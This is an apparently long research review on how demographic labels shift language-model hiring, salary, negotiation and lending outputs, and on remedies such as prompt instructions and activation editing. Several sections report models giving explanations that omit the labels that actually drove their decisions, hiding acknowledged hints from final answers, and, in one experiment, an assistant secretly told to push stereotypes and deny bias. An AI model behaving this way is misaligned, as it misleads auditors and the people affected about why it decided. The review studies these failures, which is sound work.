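A label can affect the same model's output differently depending on whether the model gives a number, a list or a paragraph. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested all three kinds of output on the same 2,484 anonymous résumés from 24 occupational fields. They made twelve versions of each résumé, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same.

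The versions differed in four kinds of cue:

- the name and title, such as "Mrs. Emily Walker" or "Mr. Ryan Allen";
- the pronouns after the name;
- a sentence about memberships and, for some groups, a language;
- descriptions with gender associations, such as "understanding" and "people manager" for a woman, or "technical" and "technical lead" for a man.

Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) read every version both as an ordinary recruiter under time pressure and as a senior HR expert with fairness training. In separate requests, each model estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation, which the researchers call a rationale.

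When the models used the whole profile, their average salary estimate was higher for men than for women in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average. Prompting the model to act as a fairness-trained expert significantly reduced this gap only for GPT-3.5, by $321. Telling the models to base the salary on the name alone usually widened the gap. Ethnicity had less consistent effects, which are hard to interpret because the profiles for each ethnic group also listed different memberships.

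Many audits of résumé selection found that models favoured women, but a model could recommend a woman for an interview and still suggest a lower salary for her than for a man. An employer who checked only the interview decisions would miss the lower salary.

The job lists need more care. Keita and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists as

J = jobs on both lists ÷ different jobs on the two lists combined

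Two lists of five jobs with three in common contain seven different jobs, so their overlap, J, is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. For GPT-4o-mini in the recruiter role, the top five jobs for the male and female versions of a résumé had an average overlap of only 0.37. This low overlap is not evidence of bias, because the model suggested different jobs even when the prompt stayed the same. In a small check with eight other résumés, the lists from two identical prompts had an overlap of 0.52, and those for men and women 0.53. The type of job did differ slightly by gender, with the first suggestion being a managerial job 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men.

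In the rationales from all ten combinations, the share of adjectives expressing warmth was 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the share expressing agency was 0.33 to 2.09 points higher for men.

### When a model repeats the prompt

However, the researchers had put warm words into the women's profiles and agentic words into the men's. If a profile calls a woman "empathetic" and the model repeats the word, it may be copying the profile without adding a stereotype of its own, so the word alone is not evidence of bias in the model.

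Keita and colleagues separated the two with another experiment. They chose 300 résumés and added two mixed versions, one with a man's name, title and pronouns but the descriptions from the woman's profile, and one the other way round. The total difference between the original male and female versions then splits into two parts:

total gap = effect of name, title and pronouns + effect of descriptions

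These are the results for four models in the recruiter role. Positive numbers mean a higher salary or more warm words with the male cue. Numbers in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Model | Salary: name, title and pronouns | Salary: descriptions | Warm words: name, title and pronouns | Warm words: descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | (−0.41%) | +1.03% | (+0.64 points) | −3.59 points |
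| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | (+0.04 points) | (−0.33 points) |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | (−0.35 points) | −1.60 points |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | (+0.23 points) | −5.29 points |

For salaries, both parts affected the estimates in three of the four models. With Mistral, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.19% and the descriptions raised it by 2.48%, for a total gap of 3.67%. When the models took the role of a senior HR expert, only Llama still showed a clear effect of the name, title and pronouns, while the descriptions raised the estimate in all four models.

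In the rationales, however, the name, title and pronouns had no clear effect on any model's use of warm words, and most of the gap came from the descriptions. Across both roles and both kinds of adjective, only one of the 16 effects of the name, title and pronouns was significant. In that case, GPT-4o-mini, as the senior expert, used slightly fewer agentic words for people with a man's name, which goes against the stereotype.

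The researchers also returned to the full set of résumés and deleted the inserted words from the rationales before counting. They had to delete the same words from both rationales in a pair. If a model called both candidates "strong" but only the man's profile contained that word, deleting it only from his rationale would make him look less agentic than the woman, although the model had treated them alike.

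After this correction, the gap in warm words in the recruiter role disappeared for Mistral and almost disappeared for GPT-4o-mini. For DeepSeek, 70% of the gap remained, so repetition doesn't fully explain it. The correction may remove too much, because a model might have chosen some of the deleted words anyway.

A model can still do harm by repeating biased wording from the prompt. If a manager describes a woman as "supportive" and a man as "decisive" for the same behaviour, the model may repeat the difference, and the descriptions may affect the salary it suggests. The remedy then starts with the manager's notes, because removing the woman's name from the prompt would leave "supportive" in place.

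The letters for Kelly and Joseph don't have this problem, because the prompts contained no description of their character for ChatGPT to repeat. When a prompt includes a biography, researchers need to check each sentence of the letter against it. Wan and colleagues proposed using a second model to pick out the sentences that the biography doesn't support, so that they can be examined separately.

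### Summaries that unsettle later decisions

Companies increasingly have one model summarise applications and another model or a recruiter judge the summaries. Small differences in wording could then affect a decision even if the second reader never sees the applicant's name. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested this with 982,656 summaries of artificial résumés. The researchers matched each résumé with real job advertisements and presented it under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups.

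Four models wrote four-sentence summaries of résumés. The first three sentences had to state facts from the résumé, and the last had to explain how well the applicant's experience suited the job. The models also had to avoid gendered pronouns.

On average, the name made almost no difference to the summaries. Their average length varied by less than one word between groups, their tone barely changed, and the factual sentences stayed largely the same. The differences appeared in a minority of the final sentences. For the same chief executive application, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under one name and listed staff management and fiscal accountability under another. The second wording sounds more like a record of responsibility than a capacity. A program that rates agency from 0 to 1 gave the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

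The researchers ran every prompt twice to measure how much the final sentence ordinarily varied between runs. They called a change large if it exceeded 95% of the changes between these repeated runs, then counted how often replacing the name caused a large change. With GPT-4o-mini, large changes were about as common after replacing the name as between repeated runs, but with the three open models they were more common after replacing the name.

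To see whether the wording mattered, the researchers asked two models to rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The judges saw the résumé, the final sentence of Gemma's summary or the full summary. If an applicant needs a score of 6 to proceed, the share of pairs of names that lead to different decisions is

flip rate = k × (8 − k) ÷ 28

where k is the number of names with a score of at least 6, and 28 is the number of possible pairs. If six of the eight versions pass, 12 of the 28 pairs disagree, which is 43%. These are the averages over 5,000 sets of eight:

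| Judge | What the judge read | Sets with scores at least 2 points apart | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Final sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Final sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

Decisions were least stable when the judge saw only the final sentence. With the full summary, they were about as stable as with the résumé, except in the tenth of cases where the final sentences differed most in agency. In those cases, scores from the full summary were at least two points apart in 15.2% of sets, compared with 7.2% for the résumé. So framing can sometimes sway even a judge with all the facts.

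No group consistently gained or lost from the final sentences. Changes in both directions cancelled out, as they did in GPT-5.4 mini's interview decisions, so a comparison of group averages would show little difference.

The name may not be the main cause of this instability. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name caused a large change in the final sentence, running the prompt again with the same name also caused one. The model's output evidently varies a lot for some applications even when the name stays the same, and a new name adds to that variation. A company could easily check for this, without knowing anyone's ethnicity, by running each summary twice and having a person review the applications whose final sentences differ most.

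### Advice on what to ask for

Labels can affect the advice a model gives to the person they describe, as well as its descriptions and assessments of that person for others. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports two Harvard and MIT audits of advice on job negotiations, in which male and female candidates had the same qualifications, experience and job.

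The first audit used 6,000 open questions that stated the candidate's gender. On average, the models recommended salaries $2,408 higher for men. The second used 80,000 prompts that revealed gender only through names and pronouns, and all four models recommended more for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The average gap was $5,820, but without Claude it would be about $2,500.

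The advice also differed in what to negotiate about. In the first audit, 80% of all mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. Standard benefits such as health insurance came up about equally often. For the second audit, the researchers turned the topics from the first into a list of 25 and asked the models to rank them. An odds ratio above 1 means that the models gave the topic higher priority for women:

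| Topic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Salary increase | 0.75 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Shares or share options | 0.61 |

To check whether this pattern matched a stereotype, Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults to rate each topic on a scale from breadwinner to caregiver. The more strongly people associated a topic with caregiving, the higher the models tended to rank it for women compared with men (an absolute correlation of 0.71). Unlike word counts, these ratings measure what the topics mean to people. The raters judged the topics rather than the advice, so their views of the candidates could not affect the result.

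Born and colleagues argue that a group average is a poor basis for advice to one person, and that the candidates had said nothing about children or preferences. They are answering the defence that women on average may care more about flexible work, so the models' advice may suit more of them. They also cite research in which differences in preferences shrank once people saw how much long-term pay they would give up for family-friendly conditions. The defence is weaker still for the salary target, since wanting flexible hours is no reason to ask for less money when nobody has offered those hours.

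The audits didn't test whether people follow the advice. Earlier research has found that people's expectations going into a negotiation affect what they get, so advice to aim for a lower target could lead to a worse result.

Each piece of advice can also look sensible on its own. A woman advised to ask about remote work has no reason to suspect bias, because she doesn't see what the model would have told a man in her position. An employer, by contrast, can compare the salaries and conditions it offers to men and women.

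## Whether stated reasons reveal the label's effect, and what reduces it

To learn whether the word "senior" influenced a recommendation, a manager may ask the model for its reasons. Researchers test whether written reasons can show this by swapping the label and also checking whether the reasoning mentions it. If the label changes decisions but the reasoning leaves it out, the explanation is unfaithful.

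Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. Applicant A was an intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man. Applicant B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. In 100 trials, the model chose B 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped only the genders, and the model chose A, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the model's explanations mentioned gender.

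Many explanations did mention age. One explanation for choosing the 54-year-old woman was that she probably had more life and work experience. The 54-year-old man had the same advantage but usually lost. Someone who read only that explanation could easily conclude that the model prefers older nurses.

Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. For each detail in a prompt, they estimate its real effect (how far the probabilities of the answers move when the detail changes) and its stated effect (how often the explanations imply that it mattered). Then

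faithfulness = correlation between real effects and stated effects

A score near 1 means that the explanations most often cite the most influential details. Gender lowers the score in the nursing example because it has a large effect that the explanations don't mention.

### From planted hints to reasoning models

In an early test, Turpin and colleagues had models write out their reasoning step by step (*Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, 2023). In one version, they first showed the models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). Patterns like this led the models towards wrong answers, which they then justified with plausible reasoning. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, averaged over 13 tasks.

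Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more room to mention what influenced the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added seven kinds of cue to prompts and examined the answers that each cue changed. DeepSeek R1 mentioned one kind of cue in 59% of these answers, five others in 6% to 34%, and the last in none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, mentioned each kind in at most 7% of its changed answers.

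Even when the reasoning mentions a cue, the user may not see it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged planted hints in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers. For DeepSeek R1, the figures were 95.5% and 72.5%. These rates come from keyword searches and are approximate. Two other ways of judging whether models had acknowledged a hint gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

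Models can also fail to mention personal attributes that determine their decisions. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers rewarded a small model for deciding loan applications by a single attribute, such as the applicant's nationality or gender. The model learned the rule but rarely mentioned the attribute in its reasoning. The researchers call the work incomplete, but they knew what drove the decisions because they had set the rewards.

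Checking a model's reasoning for prejudiced statements is also unreliable. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) analysed more than 27,000 chains of reasoning and found that some biased answers followed logically correct reasoning. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6 in most cases.

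### Realistic details bring the gaps back

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested both hiring decisions and the reasons given for them. They took up to 120 real information technology résumés, gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman, and asked the model to decide whether to interview the person.

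Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions: a reminder that discrimination is illegal, a stronger warning against favouring or disadvantaging any group, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement of fairness principles. Earlier studies had found that such instructions reduced bias, and the gaps were indeed mostly small when the prompt was short and generic. The researchers then added realistic details, such as Meta's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

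The table shows the gaps in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour Black applicants or women.

| Model | Race, short prompt | Race, Meta details | Gender, short prompt | Gender, Meta details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
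| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |

Mistral has the largest average gap, about 12 points. When told to check for hidden assumptions, it invited 50.9% of Black applicants and 36.0% of white ones, a gap of almost 15 points. Even with the short prompt, GPT-4o favoured women by 6.8 points when given the same instruction.

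Whenever realistic details produced a clear gap, it favoured Black applicants or women. This also happened with details from General Motors and the software company Palantir. When the researchers deleted the passages praising diversity from Meta's careers page text, gaps of similar size remained.

Asking three commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision reduced the racial gap to an average of 0.2 points for Gemini, 2.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 for GPT-4o. When the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps rose to 7.2, 7.7 and 4.6 points respectively. When reminded that discrimination is illegal, GPT-4o invited 35% of women and 22% of men.

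One possible reason is that a label matters most for borderline applicants. With the short prompt, the open models accepted about 86% to 95% of applicants, so few were close to rejection. With Meta's details, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%, which probably made many more applicants borderline. This can't be the full explanation, because Gemma 3 27B still accepted 83% of applicants and its racial gap also grew.

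### What the written reasons left out

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' justifications by keyword and had GPT-4o review them. They found no mention of race or gender where decisions showed a significant gap. They then examined the longer reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4 in a test where it favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the demographic signal, but the reasoning contained no acknowledgement of it.

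One of these résumés described an IT specialist with a military background. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model described the candidate's skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it counted the government and military experience against him and recommended rejection. Both responses criticised the résumé's format.

A single pair like this could be due to chance. The evidence that the stated reasons are unfaithful is that recommendations differ by label across many résumés, yet the reasons never mention the label.

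Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unmentioned influences and applied it to the same set of résumés. Language models suggested details that might matter, then wrote versions of each application with and without them. A detail counted as an unmentioned influence if it met two conditions:

- it changed significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other;
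- the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

Five of the seven models tested favoured women, and five favoured Black-sounding names, usually without mentioning gender or race. The gaps were only about 3 to 5 points, perhaps because the models had to reason before deciding. In tests on loans and university admissions, every gender effect that the models didn't mention again favoured women.

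In one loan application, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its reasoning, Claude judged the same debt-to-income ratio too high in one version and acceptable given the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Overall, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

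Training a model to reason did not clearly reduce the number of influences missing from its stated reasons. On loans, the reasoning model QwQ-32B left as many unmentioned as an ordinary model from the same family.

### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so a position along that direction indicates how strongly the text suggests a man or a woman. The edit for race works like this:

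1. Run the model on short, artificial descriptions of people with typically white or typically Black names. For each layer, average the activations for each group to get r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread, and scale the result to a length of 1. This is the race direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
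4. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u is the position of v along the race direction. Suppose the average position is 5 for white names and 1 for Black names, so the midpoint is 3. The edit moves an activation at 4.6 down to 3 and one at 1.2 up to 3, and does not change the parts of the activation unrelated to u. The researchers did the same for gender, in every layer and for every piece of text. A simpler edit, which set the position to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

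The next table shows the gaps with Meta's details before and after the edit, and the change in score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Model | Racial gap | Gender gap | MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 0.3 → −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 | −0.1 |

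The edit also reduced the effect of less obvious cues. The researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black university or a mostly white one. Gemma 3 12B favoured alumni of the historically Black university by an average of 7.6 points before the edit, and alumni of the mostly white one by 2.1 points after it.

Karvonen and Marks report that the edit always brought the gap below 2.5 points, but this is true only of averages over the four instructions. With the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 3.6 points before the edit and 5.4 points after it.

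The edit can also change how many people get an interview. Gemma 3 12B invited 54% of applicants before the edit and 67% after. Removing the racial gap can't fully explain the rise, because the new overall rate was higher than the old rate for both Black and white applicants. An employer using the edited model would need to check whether it still selected suitable people.

### Criticism and evidence from other models

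In the LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a reader objected that the "realistic" prompts contained almost no information about the job. One of the paper's authors agreed and explained that the résumés were so varied that few would have suited any particular job. Another reader asked whether further training would have worked as well as the edit. The researchers had not tested this.

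Readers also disagreed about why the gaps favoured Black applicants and women. Some thought that developers had overcorrected for discrimination. Another suggested that the models imitate the hiring practices they associate with companies such as Meta. Deleting the passages on diversity doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the company's name was still in the prompt.

The direction of the bias can change with the model and the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small models on advertisements with different wording. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates, and competitive, dominant language lowered women's scores. An edit that moves everyone to a midpoint does not require anyone to know beforehand which group the model will favour.

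The reported gap sizes may also be out of date. The newest OpenAI model that Gao and colleagues tested had almost no net racial gap, though they used different prompts.

However, a model can still represent race internally when its decisions show no racial gap. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave pairs of mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3 12B. The applications in each of the 1,500 pairs differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model approved both groups at equal rates, but the difference between its activations for the two groups grew through most of the layers. The researchers could reverse nearly all of the decisions they targeted by multiplying this difference and adding it back in the middle layers. The effect was much stronger in one direction than the other, and the stronger direction was the opposite in Qwen2.5.

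The researchers multiplied the difference by 5 to 40, so the experiment shows that the information could affect decisions, not that it normally does. But they also had another model repeatedly revise the prompt, and the revised prompt produced a significant bias against applicants with Black-sounding names without openly asking for it.

### How far instructions work

Karvonen and Marks used an anti-bias instruction in every test, so their results don't show how large the gaps would have been without one. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared results with and without such an instruction. They varied the person's race and gender in 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and also recorded each model's answer when the prompt mentioned neither.

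Telling the models not to discriminate, or to ignore race and gender, partly reduced the differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people. But the instructions also moved the answers further from those the models gave without information about race and gender. The table shows the average distance from these "blind" answers, in log odds of a "yes".

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
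|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

A distance of 1.34 means that the odds of a "yes" were about 3.8 times those in the blind answer, or were lower by the same factor. An instruction can make two groups' results more alike and still increase this distance, for instance by making the model say "yes" more often for everyone. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default but favoured women when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender.

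Letting the model send a question without the labels to a fresh copy of itself worked better, and both models mostly accepted the copy's answer. But when told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used this option in only 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in only 24%, and they sometimes left a "he" or "she" in the question. A company's software could remove the labels more reliably before the model sees the prompt.

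Asking for reasons isn't a reliable fix either. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models with a request for reasons, a statement about diversity and fairness, or both. None of these consistently reduced the gender gaps. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

An instruction can even remove one preference and strengthen another. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, studied whether models reward job applicants for trusting AI. They rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés to express trust in AI, neutral use of it, or a sceptical attitude that stressed human checks. A fourth version didn't mention AI. The model chose between two versions of the same résumé, once in each order, and the score was

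preference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons × 100

All seven models preferred trusting applicants to sceptical ones. GPT-4o's score for this preference was about 81, which means that without ties it would choose the trusting version about 90% of the time.

The researchers then tried two remedies on GPT-4o. In one, they told the model to ignore attitudes to AI unless those attitudes were evidence of relevant skills. In the other, they had it score skills, impact and professionalism separately and record the attitude in a field that didn't count toward the score.

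| Comparison | No remedy | Instruction | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting over neutral | 36.6 | −41.7 | −11.3 |
| Trusting over no mention of AI | 81.1 | 4.4 | 13.6 |
| Trusting over sceptical | 80.7 | 58.8 | 54.2 |
| No mention of AI over sceptical | 12.9 | 81.6 | 63.1 |

The instruction almost eliminated trusting applicants' advantage over those who didn't mention AI, so an employer who checked only the second row would think it had worked. But it also reversed the preference between trusting and neutral applicants, and greatly increased sceptics' disadvantage compared with applicants who didn't mention AI. Separate scores had a similar but mostly milder side effect.

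The experiment shows why a test of an instruction should include groups that the instruction was not written to protect, even though an attitude to AI is not a demographic label and can be relevant to a job. For example, someone who insists on human checks may be good at oversight.

Of these remedies, editing the model reduced the label's effect most consistently, but it requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the four open models. A company that uses a commercial chatbot has to rely on changing the prompt and testing the output.

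### What an auditor can infer from a rationale

If a rationale doesn't mention the label, an auditor learns very little about whether the label affected the decision. If Claude mentioned race or gender in even 5% of the cases where its decision changed, the chance of finding no mention in Karvonen and Marks's 63 cases would be about 4%. A model's rationales could therefore hardly ever mention a group, whether or not the model favours it.

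A rationale that mentions the label gives the auditor a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the label changed the decision. Chua and Evans found that when DeepSeek R1 mentioned the kind of cue it acknowledged most often, it switched its answer only 63% of the time. For another kind of cue, the figure was 11%.

A rationale that mentions a label may still misstate the label's effect. Grok 4.1 Fast's rationales discussed applicants' backgrounds far more openly than those of the other models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. In university admissions, they listed diversity as an advantage, which suggests that the label counted in the applicant's favour. In loan decisions, they described demographic details as irrelevant, yet the model approved women 2.1 points more often. An auditor should test such a denial by changing only the label and comparing the decisions.

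Rationales are more useful when compared in pairs. If the manager's model attributes the senior employee's missed target to a difficult territory, the auditor can move the "senior" label to the other employee and run the prompt again. If, across repeated runs, the model treats the same territory as an excuse only for whichever employee is labeled senior, the label is changing how the model interprets the evidence, even though neither rationale mentions rank.

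## Evidence from deployed systems and the people who use them

Most of the evidence so far comes from prompts that researchers wrote or adapted. In everyday use, managers and teachers write their own prompts, and usually only they and the company that runs the model can read them, so an outside researcher can't take a real manager's prompt, change "senior" to "junior" and run it again. The manager may also ignore the model's answer, so a label that changes the answer doesn't necessarily change the decision.

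### Swapping names in real ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI can rerun real prompts because it operates ChatGPT. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT's paying users to test whether a user's name changes the answer. ChatGPT can learn a name through Memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations, or Custom Instructions, a profile that users write. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of conversations.

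The researchers took the first message of each conversation and had the model answer it for users with different first names. A second model, GPT-4o, compared the answers in pairs. When they told GPT-4o which answer had gone to a woman and which to a man, it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the genders. So they hid the genders and asked GPT-4o which answer, if either, would be stereotypical for a woman.

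Chance differences between answers can look like stereotypes too, so the researchers calculated

net rate = share of pairs that follow the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

One user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the model picks each meaning half the time, regardless of the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get teaching projects and the man engineering projects. In another 25%, the reverse will happen, so the net rate will correctly be zero.

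In a random sample of conversations, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. It was highest for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and stayed below 1% for the others. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of responses, such as their accuracy. In four models tested before and after reinforcement learning, a part of post-training that rewards preferred answers, the stereotypes were 3 to 12 times less common afterwards.

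Across 66 tasks, GPT-4o mini's rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions.

The results on gender are the most reliable, because GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86, compared with only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic people. GPT-4o also judged that women got the answer written in simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, counting ties as half, but its judgments of simplicity agreed only loosely with people's.

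### Labels for the user and labels for someone else

Eloundou and colleagues distinguish first-person fairness, which concerns the user, from third-person fairness, which concerns people the model assesses for someone else. A rate below 0.1% for users' names is weak evidence about how a model would treat the manager's two employees.

In many ChatGPT requests, such as fixing a piece of code, a name can hardly affect the answer, and these requests lower the average. The model can also give good answers to both Mary and John, while the manager has only one training place and must choose who gets it. The model may also treat the two kinds of label differently because they are presented differently. In the tests with Custom Instructions, OpenAI told the model in a standing message that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. A manager who writes "58 years old" in a description of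 an employee gives no such warning, and may seem to suggest that age matters.

Users may also want the model to take their details into account, as when someone asking about pensions mentions being 58. But when a manager types an employee's age into a prompt, the employee hasn't asked the model to consider it.

The net rate can miss harm to users as well, because it counts only differences that look like a harmful stereotype when someone compares two answers. A slightly lower salary target, like those that models suggested to women in simulated negotiations, might not stand out in a single pair of answers.

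The researchers swapped only first names, so they didn't test age, income or rank. Like other name-swap tests, theirs also misses the effects of how people write. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and nobody else can repeat the main analysis because privacy prevents the company from publishing the prompts. It did publish the standing messages, which let others apply the method to public conversations.

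### People who receive biased recommendations

Employers often defend automated screening by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this gives. In the experiment, 528 people in the United States chose whom to interview for 16 kinds of job.

Each participant read a job description and five men's CVs. Two of the men were white, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the fifth was plainly unsuited to the job. The participant had four minutes to choose three. The researchers discarded choices that included the unsuitable man, so each remaining choice had two men from one group and one from the other.

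Some CVs carried a recommendation that appeared to come from an AI system but that the researchers had set themselves. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, explained that "getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible" (quoted in Briefly's *AI's Recruiting Bias Is Probably Slipping by Your HR Team*). The researchers based one pattern of recommendations, a moderate bias, on how three real language models had ranked CVs, and invented the others. The table shows a statistical model's estimates of how often participants chose both white men.

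| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favour white men | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Always favour white men | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Always favour the other group | 9.3% | 13.8% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants reproduced them almost exactly. For high-status jobs, these recommendations favoured white men 73.7% of the time, and participants did so 75.0% of the time. Participants resisted extreme bias slightly more.

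However, the four suitable men were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by accepting a recommendation. People might resist more if the recommended person were visibly weaker. The experiment didn't test this, because the unsuitable man was never recommended. The participants were also online volunteers under time pressure, though in an exploratory analysis those with hiring experience did not choose differently from the others.

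Occasional disagreement from managers does little to correct a model's preference for senior employees. Suppose a model recommends the senior employee in 70% of evenly matched cases. If managers accept its recommendation 80% of the time and otherwise toss a coin, the senior employee gets the place in 66% of cases (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%).

### What makes people follow less

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing. This test, common in training on unconscious bias, uses reaction times to measure how strongly people associate two ideas, here race and social status. Those who took it first made less stereotypical choices. Their preference for Black men for high-status jobs, for example, was about 13% higher. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The change was also in which groups participants chose for which jobs, so it doesn't show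 that they relied less on the recommendations.

Noticing a bias may help more. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with German and Turkish candidates, by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. In the American experiment, participants who called the recommendations unimportant could still be swayed by them. Their choices changed by only 4% on average when extreme recommendations matched familiar stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when equally extreme recommendations went against those stereotypes.

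A preference for senior employees could be particularly hard to notice, because favouring experience often makes sense. A manager who sees one recommendation at a time also cannot see a pattern across many.

### Essays written with a biased assistant

A model's bias can also influence a decision through text that someone writes with its help, such as a performance review. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) studied a similar task by having 123 undergraduates each write a career plan for a fictional recent graduate. The graduate's record was the same in every version, but some versions used a man's name and others a woman's.

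About a third of the students worked without AI. Another third used Llama 3.3 70B with instructions to avoid gender stereotypes. The rest used the same model with hidden instructions that described men as naturally ambitious and women as naturally supportive, and directed it to suggest stereotypical jobs and deny being biased.

| | No AI | Neutral assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic sentences about men | 75.0% | 67.6% | 72.3% |
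| Agentic sentences about women | 63.2% | 64.4% | 48.1% |
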